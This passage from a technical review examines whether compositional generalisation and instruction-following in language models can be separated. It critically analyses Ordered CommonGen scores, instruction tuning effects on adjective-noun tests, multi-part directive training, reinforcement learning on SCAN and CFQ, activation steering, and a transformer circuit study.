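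The low correlations do not rule out interference between constraints either. They measure whether two constraints tend to fail in the same response, not whether adding one makes the other fail more often. Testing that would require comparing a constraint's success rate with and without a particular second constraint, while keeping the total number of constraints the same.

Whether a model that satisfies eight constraints at once is generalising compositionally depends on what counts as a new combination. That set of eight has probably never occurred in training, and the prompt is longer than most, so the task resembles a test of productivity, such as SCAN's length split. The model also has to coordinate the constraints. For example, if the first letters of the sentences must spell "DREAM", the text needs exactly five sentences, and that number has to fit with any constraints on words and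 paragraphs.

But a model has to learn the parts before it can generalise compositionally, and the average model failed almost 30% of the constraints even when given one at a time. There is also no held-out split, so nobody knows which combinations the models had seen in training. And a list of constraints has very little structure. In SCAN, "jump after run" and "run after jump" mean different things, whereas Vasileva's constraints mean the same in any order, and shuffling them barely changed the scores.

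Pyatkin and colleagues found that models trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints did better on IFEval and IFBench, even though prompts in those tests never have more than three. The models may have learned a general skill of combining constraints, but each training prompt also gave them more practice with individual constraints, which could explain the improvement too. A SCAN-style experiment could distinguish these explanations by training models on every constraint equally often, never putting certain pairs in the same prompt, and then testing those pairs together.

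## Ordered CommonGen: scoring both abilities in one task

CommonGen lets writers use the given words in any order. Ordered CommonGen adds one verifiable constraint, which is that the sentence must use the four given words in the order listed. Sakai and colleagues published scores detailed enough to check how far the task measures compositional generalisation and how far it measures instruction-following.

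### 24 orders and six wordings

Ordered CommonGen uses all 192 four-word concept sets from the 400 sets in AI2's CommonGen-Lite. Four words have 4! = 24 possible orders, which makes 4,608 ordered sets. Each ordered set is put into six prompt templates from FLAN, the collection Wei and colleagues built for instruction tuning, for a total of 27,648 prompts. A typical prompt lists the words, followed by the instruction "Write a sentence that includes all these words in the specified order."

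The researchers ran 36 instruction-tuned models on every prompt, with and without the phrase "in the specified order". The models whose size is known have 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The main test included no worked examples. The open models were compressed to four bits per parameter, which may have lowered their scores slightly. A program checked whether each output contained the four words in order, in any inflected form.

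Sakai and colleagues also included base models in a pilot study. They report that these models failed entirely to follow the prompts and often wrote nonsense, so the researchers left them out of the main test. They give no scores for the pilot.

### Full coverage times ordered rate

To pass, a sentence must include all four words and have them in the right order, so the pass rate is a product:

$$\text{ordered coverage} = \text{full coverage} \times \text{ordered rate}$$

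A sentence is complete if it contains all the given concepts, and the ordered rate is the share of complete sentences that use them in the specified order. For Llama 3.1 405B, the best of the 36 models, 98.91% of sentences were complete and the ordered rate was 75.26%, so 74.44% of all its sentences were both complete and in order.

The multiplication implies that the first figure is full coverage, the percentage of outputs that include every given word, although Sakai and colleagues describe it as the average percentage of the given words that appear, which would be mean coverage. The multiplication also works for Qwen2 0.5B (53.78% × 57.34% = 30.84%), which leaves out a word so often that its mean coverage must be well above its full coverage. In their discussion, they also treat the figure as full coverage, reporting that models included all the words in only about 37% of cases for sets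 made up of verbs. The scoring code they cite comes from CommonGen-Lite, for which USC INK Lab defines coverage as the percentage of outputs with every word.

The table shows each score without the phrase and then with it.

| Model | Full coverage | Ordered rate | Ordered coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96.07% → 98.91% | 19.80% → 75.26% | 19.03% → 74.44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.08% → 97.25% | 20.46% → 68.68% | 19.45% → 66.79% |
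| GPT-4o | 93.58% → 96.70% | 24.67% → 55.16% | 23.09% → 53.34% |
| Phi-3-mini | 74.95% → 79.85% | 62.45% → 62.04% | 46.81% → 49.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.57% → 95.69% | 16.96% → 43.04% | 15.53% → 41.19% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 54.39% → 53.78% | 58.32% → 57.34% | 31.73% → 30.84% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.28% → 80.07% | 33.52% → 29.55% | 23.22% → 23.66% |

The phrase raised Llama 3.1 405B's ordered coverage by 55 points. If it had changed only the ordered rate, ordered coverage would have reached 96.07% × 75.26% = 72.30%. About 53 of the 55 points therefore come from better ordering, and about two from including more words.

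Nearly all of the model's remaining failures also concern order. With the phrase in the prompt, about 26% of its outputs failed. About 24% of outputs contained all four words but in the wrong order, and only 1% lacked a word. Sakai and colleagues' example is one of these rare omissions. Given {number, wear, shirt, run}, the model left out "wear" and wrote about a number on the back of a shirt that seemed to motivate the speaker to run faster.

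### Models that keep the listed order anyway

A model that wrote the same sentence for all 24 orders would match one of them, or 4.2%, and a model that ignored the listed order would match at the same rate on average. The people who wrote CommonGen's reference sentences were close to this rate, keeping the order they were shown only 3% of the time.

The models kept the listed order much more often. Without the phrase, an average of 31% of their complete sentences followed it, and for a few of the smaller models more than half did. Perhaps these models work through the list from left to right.

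This makes ordered coverage alone a poor measure of whether a model responds to the directive. Phi-3-mini's 49.54% is close to GPT-4o's 53.34%, but the directive added 30 points to GPT-4o's score and less than three to Phi-3-mini's. Phi-3-mini's small gain came from including more of the words, since its ordered rate did not rise. Its ordered sentences satisfy the directive, but it would probably have written most of them without it.

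Gemma 2 2B shows that the combined score can hide two opposite changes. With the phrase, its full coverage rose by 11 points and its ordered rate fell by 4 points, so its ordered coverage barely changed.

Across all 36 models, the phrase raised ordered coverage by just under 10 points on average. Half of the models gained less than five points, including 12 whose ordered coverage fell. Sakai and colleagues conclude that language models understand the intent of the prompts. This conclusion is well supported for GPT-4o and the largest Llama models, but the evidence is weak or absent for many of the others.

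### Repeated sentences

Some models wrote the same sentence for different orders. Under one template, Gemma 2 2B responded to every order of {dock, dog, jump, water} with "The dog jumped off the dock into the water." Sakai and colleagues measure this as the share of a model's sentences that are distinct. With the phrase in the prompt, this share ranged from 76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99% for Mixtral 8x7B.

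Sakai and colleagues attribute the repetition to the word orders most common in training data, which would override the instruction. This explanation is plausible, though they did not count word orders in any model's training data. *Learning to Predict Concept Ordering for Common Sense Generation* (2023) had already started from the idea that a sensible sentence puts its words in a particular order. It tested whether models fine-tuned on CommonGen write better sentences when their input words come in a suitable order.

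Exact repetition accounts for only part of the failures. About 24% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's outputs duplicated another one, but 67% failed. For Llama 3.1 405B, 2% were duplicates and 26% failed. A model can fall back on a natural order without repeating a sentence exactly, so the duplication rates understate how strongly default orders influence it. Mixtral 8x7B repeated itself least but put only 25% of its complete sentences in the right order, so varied output does not show that a model is following the instruction.

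### Prompt wording

The six templates gave quite different results. The table shows the averages over all 36 models.

| Template, shortened | Position of the words | Full coverage, without → with | Ordered coverage, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a sentence that includes all these words | Before | 81.4% → 85.1% | 26.8% → 39.7% |
| What is a sentence that includes all these keywords? | Before | 83.6% → 86.3% | 27.7% → 39.1% |
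| What is a sentence about these concepts? | Before | 77.6% → 83.0% | 25.5% → 36.9% |
| Produce a sentence which mentions all of these concepts | After | 82.0% → 85.4% | 22.8% → 31.8% |
| Write a sentence about the following things | After | 77.1% → 83.9% | 27.9% → 30.6% |
| Generate a sentence that includes all the following words | After | 85.8% → 87.9% | 17.8% → 28.9% |

When the prompt includes the phrase, scores on the best and worst templates are 11 points apart, more than the average effect of the phrase itself. Models did better on all three templates that list the words before the request than on any of the three that list them after it. That could be a coincidence, since there are only three templates of each kind and their wording differs in other ways.

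Two of the templates require only a sentence "about" the words, not one that includes them all. These two had the lowest coverage without the phrase and gained the most with it, five to seven points compared with two to four for the others. Sakai and colleagues note that the phrase generally improves coverage and suggest that explicit directives to include the words encouraged models to use them. The template scores suggest, more specifically, that a directive about the order of the words implies that all of them should appear, and that this matters most where the prompt hasn't already required it. When these two templates lack the phrase, leaving out a word is hardly a failure to follow a directive.

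### Nouns and verbs

Averaged over the models, full coverage was highest for sets of four nouns (91%) and lowest for sets of four verbs (37%). But the ordered rate was highest for the all-verb sets, at 64%, compared with 45% for the all-noun sets. Sakai and colleagues take this as a sign of relatively strong instruction-following once a model has included every word. Alternatively, the sentences that include all four verbs may be easier to order, because they are often lists of actions, which can go in almost any order.

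The sets with two nouns and two verbs allow a fairer comparison between patterns, because each set contributes four orders to every possible pattern. The patterns therefore use the same words and differ only in the required positions of the nouns and verbs.

| Required pattern | Full coverage | Ordered rate |
|---|---|---|
| verb, noun, verb, noun | 84.8% | 54.5% |
| verb, noun, noun, verb | 84.8% | 40.7% |
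| noun, verb, noun, verb | 83.7% | 34.9% |
| verb, verb, noun, noun | 83.5% | 34.8% |
| noun, verb, verb, noun | 83.2% | 34.7% |
| noun, noun, verb, verb | 84.3% | 32.3% |

Full coverage hardly varies across patterns, but the ordered rate ranges from 32% to 55%. English has an easy construction for the top pattern, as in "throw the frisbee and catch the ball", but no equally easy one for two nouns followed by two verbs. The directive is the same in every row, so the spread may reflect how hard each sentence is to build. But a model that ignored the directive and wrote a natural sentence would also match natural patterns more often. Separating these explanations would require the same breakdown for prompts without the ordering phrase, which Sakai and colleagues do not report.

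### Orders that no model could write

In an appendix, Sakai and colleagues ask which ordered sets are too difficult for every model. They count a model as having solved an ordered set if it passed under at least one of the six templates. They report that each of the 4,608 ordered sets was solved by at least one model. This seems to contradict their statement that, for 33 of the 192 concept sets, no model could write a sentence for "any of their permutations".

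The accompanying chart shows 159 concept sets for which at least one model solved all 24 orders. The other 33 are those for which no single model solved all 24, so "any" must mean "all". Even for these 33 sets, the best model solved at least 18 orders, and at least one model solved each order.

The same data help explain why models fail. On average, a model solved about 65% of the ordered sets under at least one template but passed only 34% of individual prompts. So on about 30% of all prompts, the model failed to follow an order that it managed under another wording. These account for nearly half of all failures.

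In those cases the model evidently could produce a sentence with the words in that order, so a lack of compositional ability is not a good explanation. But some of the successes are luck. A model that ignored the order would have a 4.2% chance of matching it on each attempt, or about a 23% chance of matching it at least once in six independent attempts. The other half of the failures, where a model never succeeded, could have either cause.

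### "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick"

Sakai and colleagues were interested in priming, people's tendency to repeat patterns they have just encountered. They gave each model a worked example with the words *apple, place, tree, pick* and the answer "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick." This pattern works for any four words in any order, so a model that copied it would always pass.

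The example raised ordered coverage from 74.44% to 87.79% for Llama 3.1 405B and from 66.79% to 75.81% for Llama 3.3 70B. Four other models gained up to three points, and the remaining 30 did worse. Mistral 7B fell furthest, from 40.71% to 22.12%.

With the example, full coverage rose in 32 of the 36 models, but the ordered rate usually fell. Gemma 2 2B's full coverage rose from 80% to 86%, while its ordered rate fell from 30% to 11%. Models also repeated themselves more, and Sakai and colleagues often saw them write ordinary sentences instead of following the pattern. These models seem to have learned from the example to include every word but not to keep the order, although it showed both equally well.

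Llama 3.1 405B did not simply copy the pattern either. Sakai and colleagues measured the similarity between a model's 24 sentences for the same words using BLEU, a 0-to-100 score based on shared sequences of up to four words. Two versions of the "favorite words" sentence with the words shuffled would score roughly 50 against each other. Llama's sentences averaged 14.65 with the example and 12.54 without it. It therefore can't have used the pattern for much more than half of its sentences, even if the others had nothing in common. The example may have helped by showing that order takes priority over a natural scene, but we can't tell from the published scores how many of the new successes were lists.

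The pattern also affects how to interpret the main test, because none of the six templates mentions an everyday scene or requires the sentence to be natural. "My favorite words are dog, catch, throw and frisbee" is therefore a fully correct response to the four templates that say to include all the words. A model that can't think of a scene in the required order can always write a sentence like this instead. A wrong order is therefore good evidence of a failure to follow instructions, but a correct order is weak evidence of composition, because a sentence can pass without saying who does what to whom.

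### Fluent, plausible or neither

CommonGen's other measures would detect such a list. In the prompt that Zhang and colleagues adapted from CommonGen-Lite, the judge had to prefer a sentence that describes "a common scene in daily life" and uses every word naturally. Ordered CommonGen lacks both this check and CommonGen-Lite's check on parts of speech, so "The dog throws the frisbee and catches it" passes when the given words are *dog, throw, frisbee, catch*.

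Sakai and colleagues give practical reasons for the omission. CommonGen's reference sentences do not cover all 24 orders, its test data were no longer public, and human raters or a judging model would have had to assess a very large number of outputs. They say that their main interest was instruction-following. As a relative indication of quality, they used perplexity, which for a sentence of $N$ tokens is

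$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that GPT-2 XL, an older model, assigns to each token given the preceding tokens. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. The phrase raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 405B's sentences from 44 to 61 and of GPT-4o's from 51 to 58. Sakai and colleagues conclude that models can follow the order and still write natural sentences.

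Perplexity is a poor basis for that conclusion. Wang, Deng and colleagues found in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) that it tends to be higher for short texts, falls when a text repeats itself and can change a great deal with punctuation. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares several sample texts. One made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual context had the highest. An unusual order may well lead to sentences like the one about the carrot, so a rise in perplexity need not mean that the sentences are worse.

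Similarly, Llama 3.2 1B has a lower perplexity (52) than Llama 3.1 405B (61), although it leaves out at least one required word in 38% of its outputs. Average perplexity is also sensitive to a few extreme sentences. In *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025), the CommonGen outputs of one decoding method averaged about 40, but the worst reached 1,570. Such outliers might explain why OLMo 2 13B's average rose from 132 to 434 when the phrase was added.

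There is also no held-out split, so, as with CommonGen itself, a correct sentence need not be a new combination for the model.

### People were not tested

Sakai and colleagues write that people can compose a sentence for any specified word order and that a noticeable gap remains between models and people. They cite work in linguistics and psychology for the claim about people, and did not test anyone on the task themselves. The human references for CommonGen-Lite include every given word 99% of the time, but their writers chose the order themselves.

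People could probably do the task given enough time, but they might have as much trouble as the models with some orders, or resort to lists. Giving a few hundred of the prompts to people, with and without the phrase, would show how large the gap is and whether the patterns that models fail on, such as two nouns followed by two verbs, are also hard for people.

### Reasoning models and later models

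Sakai and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, using only the first of the six templates. They compared each with an ordinary model that they treat as its base.

| Model | Full coverage | Ordered rate | Ordered coverage | Gain in ordered coverage from the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.72% | 49.33% | 43.27% | 16.58 points |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 99.09% | 85.48% | 84.70% | 70.38 points |
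| Qwen2 7B | 89.28% | 38.33% | 34.22% | 7.96 points |
| Marco-o1 (reasoning) | 79.88% | 41.65% | 33.27% | 6.90 points |

o1-mini's result is the clearest response to the directive in the whole study. Without the phrase, it wrote a complete sentence in the listed order only 14% of the time, so it was not just working through the list. But its 84.70% is not directly comparable with Llama 3.1 405B's 74.44%, which is an average over six templates. The first template was the easiest on average, and Qwen2 7B scored seven points higher on it than over all six.

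Reasoning did not help in the other pair. Marco-o1 ordered its complete sentences slightly better than Qwen2 7B but left out words more often, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. Sakai and colleagues could not afford to finish testing the larger o1, but they saw it make ordering errors too.

Reasoning might help here partly because a model can write a draft, check the order and try again. Vasileva's results for prompts with many constraints are compatible with this. Planning before writing did not increase the number of constraints that models could handle, but correcting a finished answer, or making five attempts, increased it by one or two.

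All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published Ordered CommonGen results for later ones. Vasileva's benchmark gives indirect evidence, because it includes Llama 3.1 405B, the best model on Ordered CommonGen. Llama came twelfth of 15 on that benchmark, and GPT-5.5 satisfied every constraint in a prompt about five times as often. The constraints are different, so these results can't be converted into Ordered CommonGen scores, but 75% is very unlikely to be the limit for the models of late 2026.

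## Changing the model: does one ability move without the other?

Benchmarks can show that models strong in one ability tend to be strong in the other. But models also differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them can't show whether the two abilities depend on the same thing. To find out, researchers have to change a single model and see whether both abilities change.

### The double-dissociation criterion

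Neuropsychologists have a similar problem with brain injuries. If an injury impairs a patient's ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch, the two abilities may depend on different parts of the brain, or sight may be more vulnerable to injury. Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) describes a classic experiment in which destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any part, seriously disrupted its ability to run a complex maze, while losses of up to 50% didn't affect a simpler maze habit. Both mazes may still rely on the same cortex, with the complex one needing more of it. In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber therefore looked for a second patient, with an injury elsewhere, who showed the reverse pattern. He called the two patterns together a double dissociation.

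For a language model, the equivalent would be two changes to the same model, one that affects compositional generalisation but leaves instruction-following roughly the same, and another that does the reverse. A result in only one direction might just mean that one test is harder than the other.

Even both results together would not prove that the model has separate mechanisms. Davies argues that separate modules are at most the best explanation of a double dissociation, never the only one. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (reissued 2022), Juola and Plunkett produced apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism. They attribute these to the tails of a bell curve, because some versions of a network will do unusually badly on one task by chance, and others will do so on the other task.

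### Instruction tuning and adjective–noun phrases

Instruction tuning is an obvious change to study, because it clearly improves instruction-following, as the failure of base models in the Ordered CommonGen pilot illustrates. Dhar and Søgaard (2024), in *From Words to Worlds*, examined what it does to composition. From each of four model families they took a base model with 7 billion parameters, its instruction-tuned version and a larger model. They used three tests of adjective–noun phrases and compound words:

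- ANTAILS tests whether a model can tell what follows when an adjective is added, as when "a record" becomes "a new record".
- PLANE tests whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- COMPCOMB tests whether a model's internal representation of "coat" is closer to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat". The model doesn't have to answer a question.

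Dhar and Søgaard conclude that increasing model size improves composition, except for CodeLlama on PLANE, while instruction tuning often makes it worse. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the base, tuned and larger models, in that order.

| Family | ANTAILS, model answers a question | ANTAILS, from answer probabilities | COMPCOMB, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 50%, 46%, 54% | 49%, 44%, 52% | 53%, 59%, 100% |
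| Llama 2 | 50%, 54%, 60% | 47%, 45%, 55% | 63%, 71%, 100% |
| CodeLlama | 50%, 50%, 55% | 50%, 50%, 55% | 43%, 51%, 100% |
| Mistral | 50%, 30%, 51% | 50%, 50%, 53% | 56%, 61%, 95% |

ANTAILS has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The base models did no better than that, so they showed no ability on this test that tuning could have reduced. Mistral's score fell the most, from 50% to 30%, but the fall disappears when the answer is taken from the probabilities the model assigns to the two options. All four tuned models did better than their base models on COMPCOMB's last-layer measure.

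The PLANE scores suggest that many models gave nearly the same answer every time. When it had to answer a question, Llama 2 7B was right on 98% of items like "small elephant" but only 3% of items like "red car". Falcon 7B had the opposite bias, with 7% and 95%. When scored by answer probabilities instead, all 12 models averaged between 48% and 56% over these two kinds of item, so neither size nor tuning made much difference.

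*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, contradicts the finding on size. It scored models on AddOne, the dataset on which ANTAILS is largely based, using weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for how common each answer is. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 77.58 with 7 billion parameters but 12.62 with 14 billion. Instruction tuning lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 77.97 to 18.01.

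The high scores before these apparent collapses in ability may not reflect ability. Three untuned models scored exactly 78.49, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer if that answer were right for about 85% of the items. Always giving the other answer would score about 4. A fall from 78 to 18 could therefore be mostly a change in the model's default answer. Similarly, five of the 12 PLANE scores are exactly 33.33, the score for a constant answer when each answer is right for half the items.

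Dhar and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's hidden states. The probes did better than chance in every version of the models, and tuning made little difference. The researchers acknowledge that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. But together with the COMPCOMB scores, the probe results suggest that instruction tuning changed how models answered these questions more than how they represented the phrases.

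### Training on directives with several parts

Another approach is to change the instructions used in tuning. In *Exploring Compositional Generalization of Large Language Models*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on instructions with one to four parts. For example, "Translate the following paragraph to English and summarise the translated paragraph" has two parts. For each number of parts, they used 6,000 instructions for training and 1,000 for testing, with GPT-3.5's answers as references. The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter model and measure how much its wording overlaps with the references (ROUGE-L, from 0 to 100).

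| Trained on | Tested on one part | Two parts | Three parts | Four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part | 16.7 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 20.9 |
| Two parts | 17.2 | 23.2 | 21.8 | 23.2 |
| Three parts | 17.2 | 23.3 | 22.0 | 24.0 |
| Four parts | 17.7 | 22.8 | 21.8 | 24.2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that training on more complex instructions helps with simpler ones, but not the reverse. The first claim rests on very small differences. They report an average gain of 3.1% for this model, but that figure leaves out the cases in which the score fell. With those cases included, the average gain is about 1.6%. Across both model sizes and both tuning methods they tried, it is 0.2 points.

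The losses in the other direction are larger, but most come from models trained on one-part directives. Those directives came from an existing dataset, Alpaca, while Yang and colleagues generated the rest, so the source of the directives may matter as much as the number of parts. The model trained on two-part directives scored within a point of the specialised models on three- and four-part directives. The study is also weak evidence about either ability, because word overlap doesn't measure whether a model carried out each part.

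In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) used verifiable constraints instead, such as "answer in Spanish" or "use 10 to 50 words". For each of 15 constraints, they trained an artificial token to have the same effect as the written instruction. They then trained one more token to join two of the others, using pairs drawn from 11 of the constraints and keeping the rest of the model fixed. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B met every constraint when at least one was among the four not used to train the joining token.

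| Form of the directives | Two constraints | Three constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Written out | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Tokens side by side | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Tokens joined by the trained token | 76.9% | 59.5% |

Here, training on pairs did carry over to triples, contrary to what Yang and colleagues' work would suggest. Adding triples to Qwen3-14B's training lowered its accuracy on the held-out triples from 68.0% to 63.9%. The advantage over written directives did not extend to Llama 8B, which did about equally well with either.

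The constraints were new only to the joining token, since the underlying model had already been tuned to follow directives. The held-out combinations also seem harder, because written directives scored 71.8% on them and 90.7% on the other pairs. Even so, the joining token improved a model's handling of new combinations without any change to the tokens being combined. Because it combines directives, the same score is evidence of both compositional generalisation and instruction-following, and can't separate them.

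### Reinforcement learning on SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu compared two ways of training the same models on compositional benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict each next token of the correct output. Reinforcement learning scores whole outputs, much as in the IFBench experiments. Here the model writes eight answers to each input, and training favours those whose reward $r_i$ is above average, as measured by $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards.

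The simpler of their two rewards is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The other gives partial credit, $0.1\,R_{prim} + 0.2\,R_{comp}$. $R_{prim}$ is the share of the required symbols that appear, in any order. $R_{comp}$ is the share of positions at which the pattern of repetition is right, whatever the symbols. For "jump twice and turn left", the correct output is JUMP JUMP LTURN. The answer RUN RUN LTURN has the right pattern but only one of the two required symbols, so it earns 0.25 out of 0.3. The wrong answer LTURN LTURN JUMP would earn the full 0.3, because it has both symbols and the right pattern.

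They further trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Besides SCAN, COGS and GeoQuery, they used CFQ, in which a model turns questions into database queries. CFQ's three splits make the combinations in the test set as different as possible from those in the training set.

| Split | Llama: supervised | Exact-match reward | Partial credit | Qwen: supervised | Exact-match reward | Partial credit |
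|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 23.4% | 18.4% | 22.7% | 21.8% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 70.7% | 78.1% | 79.1% | 78.8% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, template | 50.4% | 52.5% | 52.1% | 73.7% | 75.3% | 77.9% |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2% | 45.9% | 46.2% | 28.2% | 32.1% | 33.8% |
| CFQ, split 1 | 91.0% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
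| CFQ, split 2 | 74.9% | 76.4% | 76.2% | 74.0% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| CFQ, split 3 | 77.4% | 81.5% | 83.4% | 73.7% | 76.5% | 75.9% |

Reinforcement learning did better on every split, but often by only one to three points. It also followed a round of supervised training and was unstable without it.

The gain seems to come mostly from choosing the right answer more often, rather than from becoming able to produce it. On SCAN's length split, the supervised Llama got 11.0% of commands right with one sampled answer, and produced at least one correct answer for 23.8% of them in ten attempts. Training with the exact-match reward raised the first figure to 18.6% but left the second at 23.8%. Fu and Liu also found, on CFQ and GeoQuery, that the wrong answers of supervised models contained more of the patterns common in the training data. Supervised training had apparently made familiar outputs too likely,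 and the rewards partly corrected that.

They did not test instruction-following afterwards. Training on thousands of SCAN commands might have left it unchanged or damaged it.

### Adding a directive to the hidden states

Activation steering changes a model's hidden states while it is writing and leaves its parameters alone. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, looked for a direction in those states that corresponds to a directive. They gave the model $N$ requests, each with and without the directive, and averaged the difference between the hidden states at the last token of the prompt:

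$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i^{+} - x_i), \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ is the state with the directive and $x_i$ is the state without it. Averaging over many requests removes most of what is specific to any one of them. On a new request, they added a multiple of $u$ to the hidden states at one layer.

The experiments tested four models on format instructions from IFEval, such as answering in lowercase. With no instruction in the prompt, the models met the requirement by chance about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt included the instruction, steering noticeably helped two of the four models. Giving more weight to a steering direction for brevity made answers shorter, and in one example cut a film plot from 324 words to 23. Directions taken from instruction-tuned models also worked on their base versions.

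Steering with such a direction failed in two cases. The direction for leaving out a word made that word *more* likely, so Stolfo and colleagues subtracted the direction for including it instead. Steering also did little when the instruction was to end with a particular sentence, probably because averaging over many different sentences had removed the one that was needed. Composition requires specifying what goes where, and a direction can apparently push a model towards a general behaviour without doing that.

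Steering slightly lowered the quality of responses in most cases and sometimes produced nonsense. According to *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), this is a common problem with steering methods. So if a steered model did worse on a composition test, it might be because steering had made its output worse in general.

It is also unclear whether models have a single mechanism for following directives. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of three models to detect whether a response met its directive, for nine types of directive. A general probe trained on all nine types was four to eight points less accurate than the average specialised probe. Specialised probes transferred mainly to related directives. Removing the information one probe relied on affected only a few of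 the others.

Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models coordinate many separate skills. That may well be right, but the removal experiment measured probe accuracy, not whether the model stopped following directives. They also report that probe accuracy was near chance until the response began, and infer that models monitor compliance as they write rather than plan for it. But some of the responses came from existing datasets. If the probed model did not write a response, probing its state beforehand could hardly show whether that response would comply.

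### A circuit for combining symbols

*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) studies a small transformer on problems like those in Lake and Baroni's meta-learning work. The network answered 98% of new problems correctly. The paper traces how it solves them by following the network's attention heads, the components that copy information from one position in a sequence to another.

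Suppose the prompt gives A = RED, B = BLUE, D = PINK and the example "A S D" = PINK RED, so that S swaps the symbols on either side of it. The question is "B S A". The network works as follows:

1. One head matches each symbol in the examples with its copy in the question and records its position there. A is third and B is first.
2. Another head passes these positions on to the colours, so RED is marked as third and BLUE as first.
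3. Two more heads trace each colour in the example's answer back to its symbol. PINK, which comes first in that answer, belongs to D, the third item in "A S D".
4. A head in the decoder reads the example's answer in order and gets "third, then first".
5. The last head looks for the colour marked as third, finds RED, and outputs it. It then does the same for the first and outputs BLUE.

The network thus turns the example into a pattern of positions and fills that pattern with new symbols, as a rule with variables would. When Tang and colleagues disabled heads to test this account, the position information disappeared further along the circuit. They also swapped the recorded positions of A and B, which shifted the last head's attention from RED to BLUE. They did not manage to control the network's complete answers this way, because several heads do similar jobs.

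The circuit and steering results don't show that composition and instruction-following happen in separate places in a model, although the first concern attention heads and the second a direction in the hidden states. Attention heads write their results into the hidden states, and steering alters those same states, so a single process could be described in both ways. The models are also very different. Tang and colleagues' network has four layers and was given no written directives, while Stolfo and colleagues' models have billions of parameters and were not tested on composition. The circuit puts given symbols into required positions, which resembles what Ordered CommonGen requires, so a similar circuit in a large model might serve both abilities.

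### Has anyone found a double dissociation?

None of these studies shows a double dissociation, because none measures both abilities separately before and after a change. The closest evidence for one half of it comes from instruction tuning, which greatly improves compliance but brought no consistent improvement in composition on the adjective–noun tests. However, those tests did not measure compliance, and many of the scores were too close to chance to show a change in either direction.

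Training networks on more varied SCAN data had the largest effect on composition. Those networks could not follow written directives, so we cannot use them to test whether composition can change while instruction-following stays the same. Reinforcement learning has improved SCAN scores by rewarding correct outputs and, in the IFBench experiments, instruction-following scores by rewarding satisfied constraints. In both cases, the researchers tested only the ability they had trained.

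To test this properly, researchers could train some copies of one instruction-tuned model on a compositional task with invented words and others on verifiable constraints, then test both abilities in every copy. Both scores would need to start well away from 0% and 100%, so that either could rise or fall, and each kind of training would need several runs to rule out the chance effects that Juola and Plunkett describe. Researchers could also deliberately damage parts of a model. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports reliable differences between the effects of damaging attention and damaging the feed-forward parts of pretrained models, although it concerns symptoms of language loss, not these two abilities.

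The result would also depend on which instructions were tested. If Rocchetti and Ferrara are right that models follow different instructions by different means, the ability to compose might change independently of the ability to keep to a word limit, but not of the ability to use four words in a given order.
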